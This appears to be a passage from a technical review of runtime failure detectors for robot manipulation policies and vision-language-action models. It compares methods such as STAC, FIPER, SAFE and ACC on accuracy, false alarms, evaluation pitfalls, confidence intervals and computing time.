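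Sentinel's simulation results come close to this worst case. The table gives true positive rates (TPR) and false alarm rates. The vision-language model results use GPT-4o for the box task and the vote over three Claude prompts for the cloth task (Cover Object).

| Test | STAC: TPR | STAC: false alarms | Vision-language model: TPR | Vision-language model: false alarms | Either: TPR | Either: false alarms |
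|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close Box, mostly erratic failures | 0.99 | 6% | 0.77 | 9% | 1.00 | 13% |
| Close Box, mostly task progression failures | 0.65 | 3% | 0.88 | 11% | 0.96 | 14% |
| Cover Object | 0.12 | 7% | 0.85 | 7% | 0.88 | 11% |

In the second test, the combined false alarm rate is exactly the sum of the separate rates, but the combination is worthwhile because each detector catches many failures that the other misses. In the first test, adding the vision-language model to STAC helps catch only the last 1% of failures and doubles the false alarm rate. A team without failed runs would not know in advance which situation it was in.

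Agia and colleagues had several reasons for choosing OR. They designed each detector for a different kind of failure, so requiring both to agree would lose most of the benefit of combining them. Choosing weights for the detectors would require data from failed runs. OR also lets the detectors run at different speeds. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond, and under AND a fast alarm from STAC would have to wait for it. However, the vision-language model has no calibrated threshold, so Sentinel as a whole has no guaranteed false alarm rate.

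The AND rule suits detectors that tend to raise false alarms for different reasons. RND-OE's false alarms come from unfamiliar scenes that the policy can handle, and ACE's come from moments of harmless uncertainty. If these false alarms rarely coincide in successful runs, each detector can have a lower threshold than it could alone. Römer and colleagues tested both rules with all three types of threshold. Detection times are fractions of the time limit.

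| Rule | Threshold | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | per-step | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| AND | band | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| AND | constant | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| OR | per-step | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| OR | band | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| OR | constant | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

With per-step thresholds, OR caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs, almost always near the start. Comparing the rules at the same type of threshold is a little unfair to OR, which needs stricter thresholds. It is fairer to compare AND with per-step thresholds to OR with constant ones, since both caught just over 90% of failures. AND raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs and OR in 57%, though OR's alarms came earlier.

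Römer and colleagues combined FIPER's two scores with AND and used per-step thresholds because this had the highest time-weighted accuracy. Their false alarm theorem covers the band but not per-step thresholds. The band has the same balanced accuracy but catches fewer failures and catches them later. They also tried a weighted sum of the two scores, but it added another setting to tune and did not improve the results.

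The averages over their five tasks put FIPER ahead of the other methods. RND-A applies random network distillation to the policy's actions.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Time-weighted accuracy | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| ACE alone | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| logpZO | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| STAC | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| RND-OE alone | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| RND-A | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
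| PCA-kmeans | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

The averages overstate the case for combining the scores. On the three simulated tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy was at most 0.01 higher than that of ACE alone. Most of its average lead comes from the chair task, where it scored 0.96 and ACE scored 0.80 on only 20 rollouts.

### When failures are rare

Balanced accuracy gives failed and successful runs equal weight, but a robot in use should succeed much more often than it fails. If 10 of 100 runs fail, FIPER's usual setting catches about 9 of the failures. It also raises false alarms in 35% of the 90 successful runs, or about 32, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms are correct.

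| Setting, with 10 failures in 100 runs | Failures caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, per-step | 9.1 | 31.5 | 22% |
| AND, band | 7.2 | 14.4 | 33% |
| AND, constant | 5.9 | 11.7 | 34% |
| OR, constant | 9.3 | 51.3 | 15% |
| OR, per-step | 10.0 | 85.5 | 10% |

These figures are probably too pessimistic for a robot in familiar surroundings, because many of the test runs had altered conditions that make false alarms more likely. If a band kept false alarms to 5% of successful runs and still caught 72% of failures, 100 runs with 10 failures would produce 7.2 correct alarms and 4.5 false ones on average, so 62% of alarms would be correct.

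The table also helps in choosing between settings with equal balanced accuracy. Moving from the band to the per-step threshold catches about 2 more failures per 100 runs and adds about 17 false alarms. Leaving aside the value of earlier warnings, the move is worthwhile only if a missed failure is at least nine times as bad as a false alarm. Römer and colleagues suggest that early warnings may justify more false alarms in surgery, whereas in a warehouse a misplaced object is often harmless and a person has to check every alarm.

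## Testing whether a detector works

A team can build and calibrate a detector with successes alone, but testing it takes failures, because only failed runs show what it misses. The usual test works like this:

1. Run the policy many times, save the observations and label each rollout as a success or a failure.
2. Set aside some successful rollouts for calibration, and fix the detector's settings.
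3. Replay the remaining rollouts through the detector and record the first alarm in each.
4. Compare the alarms with the labels.

Researchers can compare several detectors on exactly the same runs by replaying recordings. But replaying doesn't show the problems a slow detector would cause in a live run, where the robot keeps moving while the detector computes a score.

### Run length gives the answer away

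In many simulated benchmarks, a successful run stops as soon as the robot completes the task, while a failed run continues to the time limit. Any score that tends to grow with time will then be higher for failed runs, even if it contains no information about failure.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs and executes eight actions per decision, on the ten bowl-and-plate tasks of LIBERO-Spatial. Successful runs took a median of 13 decisions, while failed runs took a median of 28. The number of decisions alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000.

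They then scored four detectors on the same 500 runs, first on whole runs and then on only the first five decisions, which every run reached.

| Score | AUROC, whole run | AUROC, first five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the action when the instruction is reworded | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Change in the action when the image is altered | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Change in the action when noise disturbs the activations | 1.000 | 0.539 |
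| Consistency with the previous plan | 1.000 | 0.629 |

The whole-run figures use the highest value that each smoothed score reached. This maximum tends to be higher in longer runs, even without a running total. Suppose a score is pure noise, drawn independently at each decision. A failed run gives 28 draws and a successful run 13, and each of the 41 draws is equally likely to be the largest. The failed run therefore has the higher maximum with probability 28/41, which gives an AUROC of 0.68. With a running total of positive noise, the AUROC would be close to 1.

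The measured values are above 0.68, so these scores probably aren't pure noise. They may drift upwards in every run, or rise once the robot has been stuck for a while. But an alarm that comes only after a successful run would have ended warns no earlier than a simple time limit would.

Only 14 of the 500 runs failed and all four confidence intervals include 0.5, so the low scores on the first five decisions don't show that the detectors are useless. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an extra mug in the scene, which gave 51 failures. On the first five decisions, the score based on rewording reached 0.600 and the other three were between 0.50 and 0.53. Even the rewording score would be a poor alarm, because a threshold that caught 80% of failures would also flag 68% of successful runs.

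To test later warnings fairly, they compared runs at equal elapsed time. At decision t, they kept only the runs still in progress and used only the scores up to that point. All of these runs have lasted equally long, so run length can't be used to tell failures from successes. By about the twelfth decision, plan consistency and the activation score reached 0.70 to 0.79. Both measures therefore carry information about failure, though far less than 1.000 suggests. One limitation is that the successful runs still in progress at that point are the slow ones, which may look more like failures than typical successes do.

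The consistency score in this test is also a reduced version of ACC, the single-plan check. OpenVLA-OFT executes each chunk in full, so successive plans don't overlap. The score therefore compares only the last action of one chunk with the first action of the next.

Every test should include elapsed time as a baseline, because a detector is worth having only if it does better than a clock.

### Which published tests a clock could pass

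Li and colleagues did not check whether published detectors benefit from differences in run length, but some tests rule out that advantage. *SAFE* cut every LIBERO rollout to the length of the shortest one for its task, and Zhu and colleagues compared runs after 60 actions. On physical robots, Seligmann and colleagues let every run continue to the time limit and trained the policies to return to a home position and stand still after finishing. This removes the difference in length, but a score that only tracks movement could still distinguish a robot at rest from one still attempting the task. Seligmann and colleagues do not say whether they also did this in simulation.

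STAC is more sensitive to run length because it compares a running total with a constant threshold. Römer and colleagues report that the Push-T rollouts released by Agia and colleagues lasted 31 decisions on average and 38 at most, and that about 35% succeeded. If every failed run lasted 38 decisions, the successful ones averaged about 18, because 0.35 × 18 + 0.65 × 38 ≈ 31. The total for a failed run would then include about twice as many distances as the total for a successful one. Some of STAC's accuracy on Push-T may therefore come from failed runs lasting longer, and comparing it with a clock baseline would show how much.

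Run length affects FIPER less than its long windows suggest. FIPER sets its threshold for each decision from the same decision in the calibration runs, so length gives a run no advantage until it lasts longer than those runs did. On the chair task, the average run lasted 8 decisions, and the alarm came after about 6 on average.

The whole-run results of Bhardwaj and colleagues remain open to this objection, since their progress score includes elapsed time and they report no clock.

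### Choosing settings on the test data

A detector that learns only from successes can still depend on failures if its developers choose its settings using test results. Römer and colleagues did this when they evaluated FIPER, choosing each method's window and threshold type by its results on the test tasks. Windows of 1 to 50 decisions and three threshold types gave them 150 combinations for a detector with one score, and up to 7,500 for FIPER, which has two windows.

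Choosing the best of many settings inflates the result, especially on small test sets. A useless detector that raises an alarm in a random half of all runs has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on average. If a team tries ten such detectors on a test set of ten failures and ten successes and reports the best one, the expected score is about 0.67.

The inflation in FIPER's results is probably much smaller. Windows of 14 and 15 decisions give nearly the same alarms, so 150 combinations amount to far fewer independent attempts. The same setting also had to work on all five tasks, and the three simulated tasks had 300 to 800 test runs each. Every competing method was treated the same way, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the scores. Still, FIPER's time-weighted accuracy was only 0.02 higher than that of ACE alone, and a wider search could explain a gap that small.

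Seligmann and colleagues tuned ACC's smoothing and minimum velocity on one physical task and one simulated task suite, and included both in their reported results. ACE needed more adjustment in their tests. Its cell size was 0.1 of the normal range of motion for π0.5 in simulation, but 0.0001 of it for X-VLA. A team with a new policy and no examples of failure would have no obvious way to find the right cell size.

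A better procedure would be to choose the settings on four tasks, test on the fifth, and repeat until each task has been the test task once. Choosing the settings still uses failures, but none from the test task, so the results show how well settings from earlier tasks carry over to a new one.

### Testing on runs that resemble the training runs

A test is also too easy if its runs closely resemble those used to train the detector. Mahato and Ren (2026) show how good the results of such a test can look in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They ran OpenVLA on five long LIBERO tasks with a black rectangle over part of the camera image, which cut its success rate from 57% to 17%. They then trained a logistic regression on the activations of one layer to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

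The test runs were new, but they used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training runs, so some may have been near copies. Within failed runs, the detector distinguished the last 15 steps before a failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A score based on how much the actions varied under small image changes reached only 0.496. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it and did not retrain the detector, its AUROC fell to 0.689, even though the tasks and starting positions were the same.

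The high AUROC didn't keep warnings rare either. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with an unaltered image, yet the detector still averaged 3.32 separate warnings per run on those runs. Much of this comes from setting the threshold by individual steps instead of whole runs, the same problem that Zheng and colleagues had with TIDE.

The AUROC of 0.972 also measures how well the detector finds the moment of failure within runs already known to have failed, which is a narrower task than failure detection. If a run had no recorded event, such as a dropped object, the time limit counted as the moment of failure. The detector then only had to identify the last steps of the run. A baseline that used only elapsed time could also do this, but the comparison did not include one.

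Mahato and Ren acknowledge these limits and describe their result as separability in hindsight, not prediction. For a proper test, they recommend using new starting positions and separately checking new seeds, tasks and visual changes. They also recommend computing confidence intervals by resampling whole runs, because neighbouring steps are too similar to count as independent evidence.

### Measures that reward early alarms

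Balanced accuracy gives full credit for an alarm in the last second of a failed run. Time-weighted accuracy, which Römer and colleagues call timestep-wise accuracy (TWA), reduces the credit for each detected failure in proportion to the delay:

TWA = ½ × [(sum of 1 − t/T over the detected failures) / (number of failures) + true negative rate]

Here t is the time of the first alarm and T is the time limit. Suppose a detector monitors four failed and four successful runs with a limit of 100 seconds. It raises alarms in three failed runs, at 20, 50 and 90 seconds, misses the fourth, and flags one successful run. Its balanced accuracy is 0.75. The detected failures earn 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, so

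TWA = ½ × [(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 4 + 0.75] = 0.55.

A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and so does one that flags every run at the start. Useful detectors therefore score within a narrow range, and very different ones can get the same score. In the tests by Römer and colleagues, PCA-kmeans and STAC both scored 0.57, although PCA-kmeans flagged most successful runs and STAC missed about half of the failures.

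TWA also depends on the time limit. If the limit in the example were 200 seconds and the alarms came at the same times, the score would rise from 0.55 to 0.65.

Seligmann and colleagues developed a measure that doesn't require choosing a threshold. For each possible threshold, they compute the precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and the penalised detection time. The penalised detection time is the average time of the first alarm in failed runs, as a fraction of the time limit, with each missed failure counted as 1. They then plot this time against precision and calculate the area under the curve, called AUCPDT, which is lower for better detectors.

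In an invented test with five failed and five successful runs, three thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision | Penalised detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| High | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

To get a precision above 0.5, an operator has to move to the middle threshold and accept its detection time of 0.5. To get above 0.8, the operator has to accept 0.8. The area is therefore

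(0.8 − 0.5) × 0.5 + (1.0 − 0.8) × 0.8 = 0.31.

The curve starts at the failure rate, here 0.5, because flagging every run immediately gives that precision. The worst possible area is 1 minus the failure rate, so AUCPDT values are not directly comparable between policies with different failure rates.

Neither measure accounts for when a run went wrong. If a detector flags an unfamiliar object at the first step and the robot drops something else a minute later, the alarm counts as a very early detection. Seligmann and colleagues defend leaving this out, arguing that marking the moment of failure takes a lot of work and is arbitrary when a policy can retry.

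Their simulated results on LIBERO-Plus, with more than 2,300 runs in each of four task suites, show how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives averages over the suites. The last row shows what a detector with no useful signal would score, based on how often each policy failed.

| Detector | X-VLA: precision-recall area | X-VLA: AUCPDT | π0.5: precision-recall area | π0.5: AUCPDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
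| ACE | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Flow-matching loss | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| STAC | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| ACC | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| LLMD | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| ACC or LLMD | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| No useful signal | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.84 |

With X-VLA, STAC has the best area under the precision-recall curve and the worst AUCPDT. It separates failed from successful runs almost perfectly, but it raises alarms late.

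### Why STAC's ranking changes between papers

STAC was the most accurate detector in Agia and colleagues' Push-T tests, but its balanced accuracy fell from above 0.90 to 0.71 when Römer and colleagues tested it on rollouts from the same dataset. A likely cause is that Römer and colleagues replaced STAC's running total with a sum over 15 decisions, which discards evidence from earlier in the run and removes most of the benefit of run length. They suggest that STAC has trouble when a policy commits to one of several modes. This may explain its poor results on their block tasks, but not the drop on Push-T, where the policy had the same modes in both tests.

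When Xu and colleagues kept the running total, STAC was sometimes the most accurate score, but its alarms came, on average, later than successful runs ended. Such delays are expected with a constant threshold, because it has to be above the total for a complete successful run. A failed run can trigger an alarm before a successful run would have ended only if it accumulates distance faster than normal. If it accumulates distance at the normal rate for the first half of a successful run's length and at twice that rate afterwards, the alarm comes about three quarters of the way through that length.

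Xu and colleagues also ran STAC on four other tasks with its Push-T settings. Replacing STAC's constant threshold with a band made its alarms earlier but not always more accurate, so the threshold explains STAC's delay better than its accuracy.

The gap between X-VLA and π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus is harder to explain, because Seligmann and colleagues tested STAC in the same way on both policies. Thresholds set from successful runs show the same gap. STAC apparently caught every X-VLA failure but only 20% to 44% of π0.5's, depending on the suite. (These figures assume that the paper's table of alarms has the STAC and LLMD columns swapped. As printed, "ACC or LLMD" catches fewer X-VLA failures than LLMD alone, which is impossible.)

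X-VLA fails about 36% of the time and π0.5 about 17%. Guessing would achieve a precision-recall area about equal to the failure rate, so 0.45 is well above guessing for π0.5. The difference in failure rates can't be the main cause of the gap in scores, though, because a perfect ranking scores 1.00 at any failure rate.

The failures of π0.5 may be harder to detect in general, since every detector in the table did worse on that policy. But STAC's area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.55, while the other detectors' areas fell by only 0.09 to 0.23.

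Run length could have helped STAC reach 1.00 with X-VLA in simulation if those runs stopped at success. On physical robots, where all runs were the same length, STAC did worse than guessing on five of six tasks with X-VLA. But if run length was the main reason for the simulation score, it should have helped STAC with π0.5 too.

Chunk length is the most plausible cause specific to STAC. In simulation, π0.5 used chunks of 5 actions and X-VLA chunks of 20. With chunks of 5, the robot has to replan after at most 4 actions for successive plans to overlap, and Agia and colleagues found that STAC caught fewer failures when the robot replanned that often. In *SAFE*, STAC also did no better than guessing with the related policy π0 on LIBERO, though with only ten samples per decision. However, short chunks should also affect ACC, which still scored 0.75 with π0.5. Seligmann and colleagues varied the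 overlap for ACC but not for STAC, so the explanation remains untested. Running STAC on π0.5 with longer chunks would test it directly.

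## Results and running costs on physical robots

Someone has to reset the scene after every attempt on a physical robot, so many hardware tests contain only 10 or 20 failures. A monitor that computes its score slowly may warn too late, even if the score is accurate.

### Pushing a chair and folding a rope

Agia and colleagues tested Sentinel, which combines STAC with a vision-language model, on a wheeled base carrying a seven-joint Kinova arm. The robot had to push a chair under a round table. Its diffusion policy learned the task from 15 videos of people doing it. Failures usually began when the chair turned to one side as the robot pushed. Agia and colleagues expected both detectors to do well because such failures are erratic and easy to see. They set STAC's threshold from 10 successful runs and tested on 10 successes and 10 failures.

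| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of sampled actions | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10.7 s |
| Gap to the closest new plan | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9.5 s |
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o with video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| STAC or GPT-4o (Sentinel) | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

STAC and GPT-4o missed different failures, so Sentinel, which combines them, caught all ten. But its balanced accuracy of 0.95 was no higher than GPT-4o's alone, because the extra failure it caught came with one false alarm. Its clearer advantage was raising alarms about three seconds earlier on average. GPT-4o also did better here than in simulation, perhaps because photographs of a real room resemble its training data more than rendered images do.

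These results can change noticeably if one or two runs turn out differently. When Agia and colleagues cut the number of predicted actions per chunk from 16 to 8, STAC caught all ten failures and raised two false alarms. With 12 actions, it caught eight failures and again raised two false alarms. These differences are too small to identify the best chunk length.

Römer and colleagues later ran FIPER, which requires both novelty and high action entropy to flag a failure, on the chair recordings that Agia and colleagues had published. FIPER caught every failure with a true negative rate of 0.93. Römer and colleagues also tested STAC, but their results are not directly comparable with those in the table because they used a different window and averaged over ten threshold settings. It is also unclear how many of the test runs succeeded. Römer and colleagues list 20 test runs with a success rate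 of 0.67, which would be 13.4 successes, whereas Agia and colleagues report 10.

In their own hardware test, Römer and colleagues had a Franka arm, a common research robot, fold a rope into a pretzel shape. They calibrated on 10 successful runs and tested on 20 runs in which they first moved or twisted the rope. Ten of these runs failed, eight because of the rope's position and two because of the twist. A twisted rope looks normal at first but springs back after the robot lays it down, so a monitor can't detect this problem from the first image.

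| Detector on the rope task | Balanced accuracy | Average time of first alarm, as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| FIPER | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| ACE alone | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| RND-OE alone | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| STAC | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| logpZO | 0.65 | 0.24 |

ACE alone caught all ten failures, as did FIPER, which also requires novelty before it raises an alarm. The novelty requirement raised the true negative rate from 0.64 to 0.70, so it avoided less than one false alarm per ten successful runs. It also delayed the average alarm from about the 9th decision to the 23rd, out of at most 70. An operator who wants to intervene before the robot tangles the rope might prefer ACE alone.

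### Folding towels and wiping up spills

Xu and colleagues used two Franka arms for two longer tasks. In the first, the arms fold a red towel twice and push it to a corner of the table. In the second, one arm sets a fallen cup upright while the other wipes up the spill and puts the cleaning towel back. They ran a flow-matching policy on both tasks and also ran a diffusion policy on the second.

Three changes made the tasks harder. In some towel-folding runs, a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold. In others, the towel started crumpled, with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it. In the spill-cleaning runs, a green towel replaced the white or grey one.

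Averaged across settings, the best balanced accuracy was about 74%, close to the figure in simulation. As in simulation, no single detector reached that average. The novelty score logpZO did best in 7 of 12 comparisons and was among the top three in 9. RND was among the top three in 8 but never first, and PCA-kmeans was among the top three in 7 and first once.

Some of these comparisons rest on very few failures. One test set for the flow-matching policy with the green towel had 20 runs and a 90% success rate, so it contained two failures. A detector's true positive rate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and missing one failure would lower its balanced accuracy by 0.25. Where failures were this rare, Xu and colleagues tried to put all of them in the test set. This gives a better estimate of the true positive rate, but the mix of runs in the test set no longer reflects how often the policy fails.

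### Recalibrating after conditions change

In simulation, Xu and colleagues could keep the thresholds set from familiar runs after moving the camera. On the physical robots, thresholds set from familiar runs gave some detectors true negative rates close to zero, so they also tested thresholds set from successful runs in each changed setting. They recommend recalibrating this way on physical robots, although the test sets differed, with 20 runs for the recalibrated thresholds and 50 for the original ones.

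Recalibrating takes robot time, especially on tasks where the policy often fails. The table shows how many successful runs Xu and colleagues used for calibration. The last two columns estimate how many attempts a team would need on average to collect that many successes, given the success rate in the 50 test runs.

| Changed setting | Success rate | Successes used | Attempts needed | Failures along the way |
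|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crumpled towel and spatula | 58% | 17 | about 29 | about 12 |
| Green towel, diffusion policy | 52% | 20 | about 38 | about 18 |
| Green towel, flow-matching policy | 76% | 20 | about 26 | about 6 |

A team that recalibrates this way also collects failed runs. It could use them to estimate how many failures the detector misses or to choose between detectors, though it doesn't need them to set the threshold. The argument that failures are too expensive to collect is therefore weaker in difficult settings, where they accumulate anyway.

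It is also unclear which successful runs belong in the calibration set. Agia and colleagues removed simulated runs in which the robot succeeded but moved jerkily or damaged something, because including them would make the detector accept such behaviour. In changed settings, successes are often slow or jerky. Removing such runs keeps the threshold so strict that the detector flags most successes, while keeping them makes it tolerate poor motion. Removing runs also limits the false alarm guarantee to successes that would have passed the same filter.

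Demonstrations are a poor substitute for successful policy runs when calibrating STAC. Agia and colleagues tried using the demonstrations, which would have required no extra robot time, but false alarms rose significantly. The policy's small errors led it into states slightly different from those in the demonstrations, so even its successful runs looked abnormal.

### Thirteen tasks with one VLA

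Of these hardware tests, the one in *SAFE* covers the most tasks. *SAFE* ran π0-FAST on a Franka arm without extra training for that setup. The 13 tasks included closing a door, placing a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth. For each task, *SAFE* collected 30 successes and 30 failures, 780 runs in all. All runs of the same task had the same length, so run length could not be used to tell failures from successes.

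*SAFE* set aside three tasks at random and trained its detectors on runs from the other ten, then repeated this with five different splits. The table compares the resulting AUROC scores with those for π0-FAST on unseen simulated tasks.

| Detector | Franka, seen tasks | Franka, unseen tasks | LIBERO, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
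| Nearest neighbours, Euclidean distance | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| logpZO, with failed runs | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Largest token entropy | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| STAC-Single | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

SAFE-MLP worked well on physical tasks it had trained on, but poorly on new ones. Its lead over nearest neighbours on unseen tasks was 0.04, smaller than the standard deviation of either score across the five splits. *SAFE* suggests that the physical tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. In two-dimensional plots of the policy's activations, failed and successful runs overlapped on the Franka but formed separate regions in simulation.

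The results for STAC-Single, which compares one sampled plan with the next, changed the most between simulation and the Franka. On the Franka, plans tended to conflict less in failed runs than in successful ones. In simulation, π0-FAST mostly failed by making unstable movements, which produce conflicting plans. One physical failure shown in *SAFE* is a frozen robot, whose successive plans may agree perfectly. If many of the Franka failures were like this, a consistency check would give them low failure scores.

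Seligmann and colleagues had better results with their own single-plan check, ACC, in tests of two VLAs on six physical tasks with about 80 runs each. ACC smooths its score over time and corrects for the arm's speed, which STAC-Single does not do. They had also fine-tuned their policies for the tasks, which may lead to different kinds of failure. There is no way to tell which difference matters more without testing both checks on the same runs.

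When *SAFE* calibrated its thresholds on successful runs of seen tasks, successful runs of unseen tasks on the Franka triggered more false alarms than the chosen rate allowed. Collecting successful runs of each new task for calibration would remove much of the benefit of a VLA, which is meant to take on new tasks without new data.

### What ten failures can show

A detector that catches 8 of 10 failures might catch far fewer than 80% in the long run. The Wilson interval gives the range of long-run rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If a detector catches a share p of n failures, the 95% interval is

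[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 8 of 10, p is 0.8 and z²/n is 0.384, so the interval is (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or about 0.49 to 0.94.

| Failures caught | 95% interval for the true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 32 of 40 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
| 35 of 35 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

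The chair test therefore can't show that STAC catches more failures than variance does, or that Sentinel catches more than GPT-4o alone. Comparing detectors on the same runs helps a little, because differences in difficulty between runs cancel out. But STAC and GPT-4o disagreed on only three failures, which are far too few to rank them. GPT-4o caught two that STAC missed, and STAC caught the other.

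False-alarm rates measured on a few runs are also uncertain. One false alarm in ten successful runs is compatible with a long-run rate between 2% and 40%. An operator would hardly notice the monitor at 2%, but would probably switch it off at 40%.

Many newer hardware tests are no larger. Ahmed and colleagues' physical tests of MIND, the monitor with named features, had 11 failures in one set and 14 in another. Even if MIND caught all 14, the confidence interval for its true positive rate would run from 0.78 to 1.00. Raising the lower end to 0.90 would require a test with at least 35 failures, even if the detector caught every one.

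These intervals account only for random variation, and they are valid only if runs are independent and conditions stay the same. Ten failures with one chair in one room don't show how well a detector would work with another chair, and more runs of the same test wouldn't show this either.

### Computing time

A monitor's running time depends mainly on whether it reuses what the policy has already computed. The measurements below come from different computers and policies, so small differences between them mean little.

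| Monitor | Time per score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.026 ms | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
| SAFE | under 1 ms | *SAFE* |
| ACC and LLMD | 1–3 ms | Seligmann and colleagues |
| logpZO | 33–40 ms | Xu and colleagues |
| Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model | about 500 ms | Bhardwaj and colleagues |
| STAC, 256 samples | 1,450 ms | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, one query in 2024 | 14,000 ms | Agia and colleagues |

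Agia and colleagues describe STAC's computational overhead as negligible because a graphics card can sample the plans in parallel, but Xu and colleagues found it too slow to include in their physical tests. Agia and colleagues scored recordings, so slow computation could not have delayed the robot in their tests.

If scoring a decision takes longer than the interval between decisions, the monitor falls further behind with each one. In the simulated box-closing task, the policy makes a decision every 0.8 seconds. If each score took 1.45 seconds and the monitor computed them in order, the tenth score would arrive 7.3 seconds after the decision it scored. The monitor could skip decisions to keep up, but it would then compare plans from moments further apart, which would share fewer steps or none. It could also sample fewer plans, as Agia and colleagues did for the box task, where 32 were enough.

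Drawing several samples slows VLAs by less than the number of samples suggests. On a consumer graphics card, *SAFE* found that drawing ten plans instead of one made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower. *SAFE* left detectors that need several samples out of its physical tests because of this slowdown. The delay may be acceptable for a robot that spends a second executing each chunk, but probably not for one that replans several times a second. FIPER used 30 samples per decision for the rope and 256 for the chair. Römer and colleagues consider its computing needs small in their tests on a workstation with a high-end graphics card, but warn that sampling could be difficult on the computers of some mobile robots.

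logpZO may also take longer than 0.04 seconds on a physical robot, because Xu and colleagues measured that time in simulation. The detector's network was a quarter of the size of the policy's in simulation, but the same size in the physical tasks. An observation had 274 numbers in the simulated Square task and 4,176 or 6,732 in the physical tasks.

Waiting for a vision-language model can use up most of a short task. In the box-closing task, GPT-4o's first alarm was based on video up to the 21-second mark, on average. Adding 14 seconds for the response would put the alarm at 35 seconds, 11 seconds after the time limit. For the chair, the same delay would move the average alarm from 12.9 to about 27 seconds. Sentinel would also be slower whenever it relied on GPT-4o.

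The 14-second figure dates from 2024 and is a poor guide to the speed of current services. Part of the delay arose because the prompt required the model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In 2026, Robometer, a smaller model that outputs a progress estimate instead of text, took half a second.

### Recordings and live alarms

Agia and colleagues, Römer and colleagues, and *SAFE* all scored recordings of finished runs. Xu and colleagues don't say clearly whether their alarms were live. They left out STAC because it would have slowed the robot, which suggests they computed at least some scores during the runs. However, they don't describe the robot stopping or asking for help after an alarm.

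Researchers have to let a run continue after an alarm to learn whether the policy would have failed, but then they can't learn what stopping it would have prevented. None of these four studies measured how much damage a monitor avoided, or whether a person who received the alarm could have stepped in successfully.

*SAFE* estimated when help would have been needed by having people watch videos of the failed runs and mark when they would have taken over. The moment was clear when the robot broke something, but not when it froze. A frozen policy sometimes recovers, so the annotators waited a few seconds before marking a failure. For π0-FAST in simulation, SAFE-MLP flagged about 40% of the failures after the first time step, long before anyone would have taken over. The robot has barely moved by then, so these alarms must mostly reflect the starting situation. They could help in deciding whether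 to begin a task, but they do not show that SAFE-MLP can detect mistakes as they happen.

Zheng and colleagues come closest to measuring a practical benefit. Their physical robot completed more tasks when live alarms made it go back and try again, but this result doesn't show how many broken objects or collisions the alarms prevented.

A team could measure harm directly by switching the monitor on for a random half of its runs and counting damage, human interventions and completed tasks in both halves. If damage is rare, the test would need many runs. Suppose the robot damages something in 5 of 100 runs without the monitor and in none of 100 runs with it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.06, so the result would narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold even though the monitor appeared to prevent all damage.
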